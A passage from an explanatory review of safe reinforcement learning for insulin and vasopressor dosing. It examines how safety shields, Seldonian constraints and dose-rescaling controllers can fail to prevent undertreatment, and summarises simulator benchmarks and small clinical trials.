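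In 2015, Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on spinal cord stimulation, in which electrodes near the spinal cord activate the nerves that control muscles. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) described a related method, StageOpt, and reported clinical experiments using it for this therapy. SafeOpt sets its safety threshold on the same quantity it tries to maximise. If that quantity is the muscle response, a setting that produces too little response counts as unsafe, so the search cannot choose no stimulation. If the threshold were on pain alone, the search could choose no stimulation.

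### Keeping current care when safety is unproven

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, start from a treatment policy that is already in use and replace it only if the data support a change. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g measures a harm the user defines. A positive g is unacceptable, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that g is positive.

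In the insulin example, the policy sets the dose a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal, and g is the increase in low glucose compared with the current policy. If the algorithm cannot show that a new policy is safe, the patient stays on the current doses rather than going without insulin. However, this also applies to a patient whose current doses are too low.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials in a simulator. A standard algorithm always changed the policy and often increased low glucose, even though its reward penalised lows. The Seldonian algorithm never increased lows, and it could find improvements with three to six months of data. Its new policies also did not reduce the overall reward.

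The constraint in this example still favours low doses, because giving no mealtime insulin would reduce lows. Small datasets strengthen this preference. Suppose lows occur on 20% of days under the current policy, and a new policy is tested directly for m days. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the statistical tools that Thomas and colleagues use, adds this margin to the new policy's observed rate:

√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

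With δ = 0.05 and 90 days of data, the margin is 12.9 percentage points, so a new policy passes only if its observed rate is 7.1% or lower. A policy exactly as safe as the current one would usually fail, while one that gives no mealtime insulin could easily pass. The reward then has to steer the algorithm away from withholding mealtime insulin.

The framework allows several constraints, so a user could also require that high glucose does not increase. A policy of giving no mealtime insulin would then fail. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the user could allow 2.5% for each constraint, which widens the margin at 90 days to 14.3 points. The added protection against undertreatment would make the algorithm keep the current policy more often.

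### What replaces a blocked dose?

A shield checks one decision at a time. The agent proposes a dose, a model forecasts its effects, and the shield compares the forecast with its limits. If the forecast breaks a limit, a rule supplies a replacement.

Take an invented patient whose glucose is 220 mg/dL and rising. The agent proposes 6 units of insulin, and the model makes these forecasts:

| Dose | Lowest glucose in the next three hours | Glucose after three hours |
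|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 220 | 250 |
| 3 units | 155 | 155 |
| 6 units | 60 | 60 |

A shield that checks only for lows and always falls back to zero would block the 6 units and give nothing. If the agent proposed 6 units at every step, the shield could block every dose and leave the patient untreated. It would allow a proposed dose of zero.

A two-sided shield could reject any dose that takes glucose below 80 or leaves it above 180 after three hours. It would replace a proposed dose of either 6 units or zero with 3 units. Sometimes no dose will satisfy both limits, so the designer needs a rule for choosing the least harmful dose or calling a clinician.

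A shield against lows did not stop two of Mguni and colleagues' constrained agents from leaving glucose high for most of the day.

Using a zero-fallback shield during training can also make learning harder. If the shield replaces every large dose with zero, all large doses have the same result, so the agent cannot learn from the patient's response which was closest to the right dose.

### How Kwon and colleagues' shield works

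Kwon and colleagues tested a shield that checks for both highs and lows. It applies these rules to an agent that recommends insulin and meals:

- **Below 60 mg/dL:** recommend rescue carbohydrates, for example 15 grams, and block insulin.
- **From 60 to 80 mg/dL:** switch the forecasts off, because small errors in this range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.
- **At 80 mg/dL or above:** forecast the effect of the agent's most likely insulin doses, each combined with every meal size. Penalise any combination that would take glucose below 80 or above an upper threshold set below 180.
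- **From 70 to 180 mg/dL:** also penalise every insulin dose above the two lowest levels.

The shield does not choose a fixed replacement. It changes the agent's probabilities:

shielded policy = Softmax(log π(a|s) + M(s, a))

M is 0 for an acceptable action and −5, −10 or −15 for a penalised one. Softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Even a penalty of −5 makes an action about 150 times less likely relative to the others.

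The replacement therefore depends on the probabilities the agent assigned to the other doses. In the invented example, suppose the agent assigns 90% to 6 units, 9% to zero and 1% to 3 units. If the shield penalises only the 6-unit dose by 10, the patient gets zero units 90% of the time. If it penalises the zero dose by 10 as well, the patient gets the 3-unit dose more than 99% of the time.

A shield that penalises the zero dose could in principle rescue a do-nothing policy. If an agent chooses zero 99.9% of the time and a useful dose 0.1% of the time, subtracting 5 from the logit for zero raises the useful dose's probability to 13%, and subtracting 10 raises it to 96%. This works only if the shield flags the zero dose as unsafe.

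As Kwon and colleagues describe it, the check for highs may fail to do this because it uses the highest glucose in the forecast, including the current level. If glucose is already 220, every option fails the check, even an effective dose, and penalizing every option equally leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Checking glucose at the end of the forecast, as in the invented example, would avoid this problem.

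The limit on doses when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL could also cause undertreatment. A patient at 130 mg/dL may need a large dose before a meal, but the shield discourages anything above the smallest nonzero dose.

### How reliable are the forecasts?

Kwon and colleagues prove that if the model overestimates glucose by no more than 10 mg/dL with a given probability, then any action that passes the 80 mg/dL check keeps glucose at or above 70 mg/dL with at least that probability. The same argument works for high glucose, with a matching margin below 180 mg/dL.

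The 10 mg/dL margin is roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in the main test. But in a separate test on unseen virtual patients, the model's average error after adapting to each patient ranged from about 8 mg/dL in adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL in children with type 1. The average error exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of the nine patient groups, so the guarantee's assumption is doubtful for those groups.

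### Results from the 72 settings

The benchmark covered 72 settings, one for each combination of eight constrained learning algorithms, three types of diabetes treatment and three age groups. The treatment types were type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. In each setting, Kwon and colleagues trained an agent on one virtual patient over simulated days, then tested it on nine others for a week each.

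Without a shield, the seven algorithms that had learned to control glucose well kept it in range 74% to 78% of the time on the new patients, about 8 to 13 percentage points less than on the training patients. The shield raised time in range most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, by 14.2 points for Lagrangian PPO and 13.5 for CPO. The same algorithms gained 8.1 and 4.7 points in type 1 diabetes, and 4.5 and 5.2 in type 2 without a pump.

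Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler shield with fixed rules. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and recommends carbohydrates when glucose is below 70. It makes the agent give insulin when glucose is above 250 and less than 2 units are still active from earlier doses.

The table separates low-glucose events (below 70) from high-glucose events (above 180). The figures are percentages, but they and time in range do not add up to 100, so they are probably not simple shares of time.

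| Patients and algorithm | Lows: no shield | Lows: fixed rules | Lows: forecasts | Highs: no shield | Highs: fixed rules | Highs: forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, Lagrangian PPO | 13.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 14.2 | 2.4 |
| Type 1, CPO | 12.4 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 7.1 | 0.2 |
| Type 2 with pump, Lagrangian PPO | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
| Type 2 with pump, CPO | 8.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
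| Type 2 without pump, Lagrangian PPO | 17.4 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.8 |
| Type 2 without pump, CPO | 16.5 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

The forecasting shield reduced lows in all 24 comparisons (eight algorithms across three treatment types), but increased highs in 11 of them, by up to 2.9 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues write that the shield reduced both for every algorithm in type 1 diabetes, but their results show slightly more highs for four of the eight.

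The fixed rules increased highs in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Blocked insulin is one likely cause, but these rules also trigger rescue carbohydrates at a higher glucose level than the forecasting shield does. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a large correction dose causes a low and the rescue meal then causes another high. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of falling back to zero insulin.

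Most of the unshielded agents caused low glucose far more often than high glucose, so the benchmark mainly tested whether a shield can restrain agents that overtreat. The exception was PCPO, a constrained algorithm that learned poorly. In type 1 diabetes, its patients had high glucose 36.7% of the time without the shield and 36.9% with it, and time in range stayed at about 35%. Kwon and colleagues explain that the shield filters the agent's proposed actions and cannot plan a treatment of its own, so a poor agent limits what the shield can achieve.

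In another test, virtual patients followed only half of the recommendations. With the shield, Lagrangian PPO still kept glucose in range 80.7% of the time, averaged across treatment types, compared with 84.4% when patients followed every recommendation. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the team chose the penalty size that gave the best time in range in each case.

### Two controllers that rescale the dose

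Another approach is to adjust the agent's dose without blocking it completely. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, multiply every proposed insulin dose by

(current glucose / 112.5) × (current glucose / previous glucose)²

When glucose is steady at 225 mg/dL, the controller doubles the dose. When glucose falls from 95 to 90 mg/dL between readings, it cuts the dose by 28%. It reduces doses further at night and stops insulin completely when glucose is below 80 mg/dL.

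This adjustment can correct an agent whose doses are somewhat too small, but not a do-nothing policy, because any multiple of zero is zero. Adding a minimum dose when glucose is high would fix this, though the controller would also need to account for insulin still active from earlier doses.

Zhao and colleagues trained and tested their controller on 30 virtual patients. The median time in range was 87.5%, with 11.8% of time above range and 0.75% below. For adolescent#002, the virtual patient to whom Fox and colleagues' agents gave no insulin, glucose was high only 21.8% of the time. The controller clearly treated this patient, but the safety module may not be the reason. Zhao and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm and a reward that is never negative, and they did not test the controller without the module.

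*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines forecasts with the same kind of rescaling. At each decision, the system simulates 30 possible sequences of doses over the next 30 minutes, discards the unsafe ones and uses the first dose from the best remaining sequence. If all 30 are unsafe, it rescales the agent's own dose, and it sets the dose to zero only if glucose is already below 54 mg/dL.

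The paper gives two definitions of an unsafe sequence, and the difference matters for undertreatment. The first rejects glucose forecasts below 70 or above 250, while the second rejects only those below 54. If glucose is steady at 260, all sequences are likely to fail the first test, and the system would multiply the agent's dose by about 2.3 during the day. A zero dose would pass the second test, although the system might still choose a different dose because it earns more reward.

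Thirty minutes is also a short forecast for injected insulin, which has much of its effect later, so the system could miss both delayed hypoglycemia and the benefit of a dose. The filter starts only once the forecasting model's error drops below 15 mg/dL, so it does not protect patients at the start of training.

In ten virtual adults, the hybrid system kept glucose in range 72.5% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the same learning algorithm alone and 69.9% for a standard insulin regimen that used announced meals. By subtraction, glucose was high about 26% of the time with the hybrid system and 29% with the standard regimen. Glucose was below range slightly more often with the hybrid system (1.5% of the time) than with the standard regimen (0.9%). In ten virtual children, the standard regimen worked better. Huang and colleagues did not test the final rescaling step separately, so its contribution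 is unknown.

The table compares how these four systems handle unsafe doses and proposed doses of zero. All were tested in simulators, and every test measured high glucose.

| System | After a dose fails the check | If the agent proposes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, forecasts | The agent's other options become more likely | Penalised if the forecast is too high |
| Kwon and colleagues, fixed rules | No insulin, with carbohydrates if glucose is below 70 | Replaced above 250 if little insulin is active |
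| Zhao and colleagues | Smaller or larger dose, or zero below 80 | Stays at zero |
| Huang and colleagues | Another simulated dose, or a rescaled one if none is safe | May be replaced by a simulated dose, but rescaling leaves it at zero |

None of these experiments started with an agent known to give no insulin. Researchers could test such an agent by adding each system to Fox and colleagues' agents for adolescent#002, without retraining them, and measuring how much insulin the patient then receives and how long glucose stays high or low.

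## What has been tested in patients?

Researchers have tested a few learned insulin-dosing systems in patients, but the studies were small, short or both. In the two hospital trials described below, the systems recommended active treatment, but physicians checked every recommendation. Most other research has used only simulators or past patient records.

### From simulation to randomised trials

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* arranges the evidence for a policy in six steps. The first four are defining the problem, checking whether the data can support a comparison, estimating the policy's value and stress-testing the result. The fifth is a prospective study, which can begin with silent testing, where the system makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. The study can then move to supervised use and a controlled trial. The sixth step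 is monitoring after launch.

Each kind of study can reveal different signs of undertreatment:

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | What happens to a virtual patient when the agent withholds treatment | Differences between virtual and real patients |
| Past records | Whether recommended doses rise with need | What happens to severely ill patients if nobody treats them |
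| Silent testing | Whether the agent withholds treatment from current patients, including when live data are late or missing | The effects of the agent's own doses |
| Supervised use | How often clinicians raise, lower or reject its doses | What would happen without the clinicians |
| Randomised trial | Whether patients do worse than under another form of care | Rare or slow harms, and effects on patients the trial excludes |
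| Monitoring | Whether doses fall after launch | Why they fell |

A silent test can make inaction look harmless. Suppose an insulin agent recommends no insulin at every step while clinicians treat the patient. The clinicians' doses keep glucose near 130 mg/dL, so most of the agent's recommendations look reasonable. If the agent set the doses, glucose might climb to 300 mg/dL. Researchers therefore need to look separately at the times when glucose is high despite the clinicians' treatment.

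Supervision can hide the same fault. If an agent withholds a needed drug in 20 of 100 severe cases and clinicians overrule it in 18 of them, only two patients go untreated. The outcomes reflect the agent and the clinicians together, and the agent alone would have left all 20 untreated. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends recording overrides for this reason. To detect undertreatment, researchers also need to record whether clinicians raised or lowered the dose.

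The insulin agent that Desman and colleagues developed for patients recovering from heart surgery is at an intermediate stage of testing. Its estimated return was 1.29 points higher than the clinicians' in the internal test, but only 0.39 points higher among 649 patients in an external dataset. In further comparisons, its recommendations were as good as or better than those of senior clinicians on safety, effectiveness and acceptability. These results concern the doses it recommended and don't show how patients fared after receiving them.

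### Insulin for type 2 diabetes in hospital

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained an insulin-dosing system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients and then tested it in a small patient trial. In training, one model learned to predict how a patient's glucose would change, and the agent then practised choosing doses on that model.

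The design made a do-nothing policy unlikely. The agent chose doses from 1 to 40 units, so it could not choose zero, and training penalised it for departing from the doses clinicians gave. The reward also penalised very high glucose as heavily as low glucose. It was 1 at about 112 mg/dL, 0 at 70 or 180, and −1 below 70 or above about 219. These values assume that the published formula has a misplaced bracket, because as printed, with a natural logarithm, it would give −1 at every glucose level. Fox and colleagues' formula also appears to have a misplaced bracket.

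Before the trial, Wang and colleagues asked 15 physicians to recommend doses for 40 past patients, then compared the physicians' and the system's recommendations with those of an expert panel. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. The average error does not show whether doses were too high or too low, so a system that always recommended about a unit too little could have scored just as well.

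They then treated 16 hospital patients for five days, with no comparison group. The physician in charge reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and could reject them, but adopted 90.2%. Patients ate standard meals, and their other diabetes drugs stayed the same.

Average daily glucose fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 on the last. Time above 250 mg/dL fell from 10.6% to 0.9%, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed. This is good evidence that the supervised system was treating high glucose, but patients might have improved just as much under their physicians alone. The team appears to have planned the trial's size assuming that clinicians would lower glucose by about 45 mg/dL, the same fall they observed.

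### A randomised comparison with senior physicians

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) added the missing comparison by randomly assigning 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals to receive doses recommended by an AI system or chosen by senior physicians. The system is probably a version of Wang and colleagues' agent, since the papers share several authors and Ying and colleagues refer to an earlier proof-of-concept trial of their tool.

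Ying and colleagues began screening patients in October 2021, almost nine months before Wang and colleagues' smaller trial started, so the two trials did not follow the order of the evidence ladder.

Both trials used sensors to measure high and low glucose, but physicians did not use the readings to choose doses. The table shows the average share of time patients spent at each glucose level.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Wang and colleagues: first day | Wang and colleagues: last day | Ying and colleagues: AI system | Ying and colleagues: physicians |
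|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 | 61.4% | 85.5% | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Above 180 | 37.5% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| Above 250 | 10.6% | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Below 70 | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% (54 to 70 only) | 3.1% (54 to 70 only) |

In the randomised trial, time in range was an estimated 2.7 percentage points higher with the system than with physicians (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The system met the team's preset criterion for being no worse than physicians, which required the lower end of that interval to stay above −6 points. For time above 250 mg/dL, the interval ran from 2.8 points less with the system to 2.4 points more. This makes a large increase in severe high glucose unlikely, although the team treated this comparison as exploratory.

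Patients in the AI group received less insulin, a median of 27.2 units a day compared with 30.2. This does not appear to reflect undertreatment, because their glucose was not higher and the difference in dose was no longer significant after the team accounted for patients' starting doses.

Physicians reviewed each recommendation on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760, so their overrides are unlikely to have hidden a tendency to withhold insulin. But every patient first spent a run-in day on insulin, and endocrinologists started or switched the regimen where needed, so the system only adjusted existing treatment. The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and five days is too short to measure the long-term complications of high glucose.

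### Insulin for high-fat meals and exercise

In type 1 diabetes, Jafar and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning system that recommends insulin for high-fat meals and for exercise after eating. High-fat meals can raise glucose for longer than expected from their carbohydrate content, while exercise can cause large swings in glucose. The system therefore has to avoid recommending too little or too much insulin.

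Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, summarise the study, in which 15 adults used the system for 16 weeks. Glucose after meals improved, and participants spent less time below 70 mg/dL after high-fat meals and after meals followed by exercise. Giving less insulin would probably not produce both improvements on its own. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the system. Decision-support systems usually leave the final dose to the patient or a clinician, but Al-Dhaleai and colleagues do not describe how doses could be overridden or whether they were limited.

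Other trials of "AI" insulin systems often don't test reinforcement learning. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, including Ying and colleagues' trial. Another of the seven tested AIDANET, a small neural network that reproduces an existing insulin controller, in six adults. In a retrospective check, 99% of its automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's. Such a trial can show whether the copy works, but not whether an agent that learns from rewards will keep treating patients.

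### A vasopressin rule that recommends more treatment

An agent can also learn from hospital records to treat more often than clinicians do. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report one such agent in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, the OVISS study. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock. Each hour, the agent chose either to start a second drug, vasopressin, or to take the null action, which left the patient on norepinephrine alone.

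The team trained the agent on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They then compared its rule with clinicians' decisions in the past records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that time (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
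| Median organ failure score at that time | 9 | 7 |

The reward may have encouraged starting vasopressin. It combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin can reduce the need for norepinephrine, so an agent could earn reward by starting vasopressin even if survival did not improve.

A high treatment rate does not guarantee that the right patients get the drug. The rule apparently recommended vasopressin for at most 2,362 (74%) of the 3,186 external patients who got it from clinicians, compared with 87% of all patients. This gap does not prove undertreatment, because clinicians may have started the drug in some patients before the rule would have. Treatment rates at each level of severity would show more clearly whether the rule selects the right patients.

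Patients whose care matched the rule were less likely to die in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This doesn't establish that following the rule saves lives, because clinicians chose who received vasopressin and when. The records also didn't include the source of the infection or how soon staff controlled it. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself improve survival.

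Confounding by severity usually makes a drug look harmful, but other kinds of confounding can make it look helpful. For example, clinicians might choose not to add vasopressin as a second drug for patients they expect to die. Those patients' deaths would then make withholding vasopressin look harmful.

The study's E-value shows how little hidden confounding could explain the result. The standard formula is

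E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1. Death was common in these patients, so the usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio. This gives RR = 1/√0.81 = 1.11 and E = 1.46, the value Kalimouttou and colleagues report. An unrecorded factor linked to both matching care and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 could therefore explain the whole association. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 could bring the confidence interval up to no effect.

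The result also depended on modelling choices. It was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and its confidence interval included 1 (no effect). Few patients received exactly what the rule recommended. Among the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended starting vasopressin and clinicians did start it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour.

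Off-policy evaluation also favoured the rule, but such estimates have the biases described earlier. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

### How probability limits stop an app from giving up

Apps that send health prompts can develop a milder form of the do-nothing problem. If early prompts seem to have no effect, a learning app may stop sending them and never discover that they have started to work. HeartSteps, which encourages physical activity, and Oralytics, which encourages tooth-brushing, prevent this by limiting how likely or unlikely a prompt can become. In general form, the rule is

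p = min(p_max, max(p_min, p_agent))

where p_agent is the probability the agent would choose, p_min and p_max are the limits, and p is the probability the app uses.

Suppose an app can send a prompt five times a day, with invented limits of 10% and 90%. The user is ill for the first week and ignores every prompt, so the agent lowers its preferred probability to 1%. Over the next 30 days, the app has 150 chances to send one:

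- Without the limits, it would send 1.5 prompts on average, with a 22% chance of sending none.
- With the limits, it would send 15 on average, with a chance of about one in seven million of sending none.

If the user recovers and starts responding, the second app will almost certainly gather evidence of the change. The upper limit ensures that the app sometimes sends nothing, so it can also learn what the user does without a prompt.

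The limits also make evaluation easier. When every choice has at least a 10% chance, the importance-sampling ratio for a single decision can't exceed 10 for any policy. In hospital records, the ratio has no guaranteed maximum. The ratios still multiply over a long series of decisions, so importance sampling works best for short-term responses.

*The Evidence Ladder* credits the HeartSteps studies with helping to establish micro-randomised trials, which randomise each person many times instead of once. This design suits decisions whose effects are quick, measurable and mostly reversible. Frequent prompts can still do harm by burdening people or teaching them to ignore the messages. The effect of prompts on health is also hard to measure. The REINFORCE trial, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, tracked pill-taking with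 electronic bottles, and the paper leaves long-term clinical outcomes to future research.

The same limits could be dangerous for drugs. With a decision every five minutes, a 10% minimum chance of giving insulin would mean about 29 doses a day, even if the patient's glucose was already low. A 10% minimum chance of withholding vasopressors would sometimes leave a patient in shock without them.

A safer version would randomise only between doses that clinicians consider acceptable for the patient at that moment. For someone with high glucose, the options might be 4 and 5 units but not zero. The agent could then keep learning about doses without withholding necessary insulin.

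### Has a remedy for inaction been tested directly?

None of the human studies described here directly tested a single change, such as a shaped reward or a two-sided shield, by comparing the same agent with and without it. The trials by Wang and colleagues and by Jafar and colleagues had no comparison group, while Ying and colleagues compared their whole system with physicians. The trials that Rodrigues and colleagues sought compare AI systems with usual care, physicians, standard dose calculators or other automated controllers. Such comparisons rarely isolate the effect of one part of a system.

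The closest insulin study tested a remedy for missed mealtime doses, but its system did not use reinforcement learning. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe this trial, in which Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues tested a neural network that detects unannounced meals and recommends insulin for them. Thirteen adults completed the trial, which compared the system with a standard predictive controller. Time above the target glucose range was 10.8 percentage points lower with meal detection, and time below range did not differ significantly. This suggests that a system can reduce undertreatment without causing many more low glucose episodes, at least in a small group.

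Researchers could not ethically let an agent known to withhold needed treatment control a patient's care. They could first run both versions silently on the same patients and count how often each withholds treatment in severe states. If clinicians judged both versions acceptable, a supervised randomised trial could follow. The trial would need to compare proposed doses as well as patient outcomes, because clinicians might correct the worse version's doses and so make outcomes look the same in both groups.
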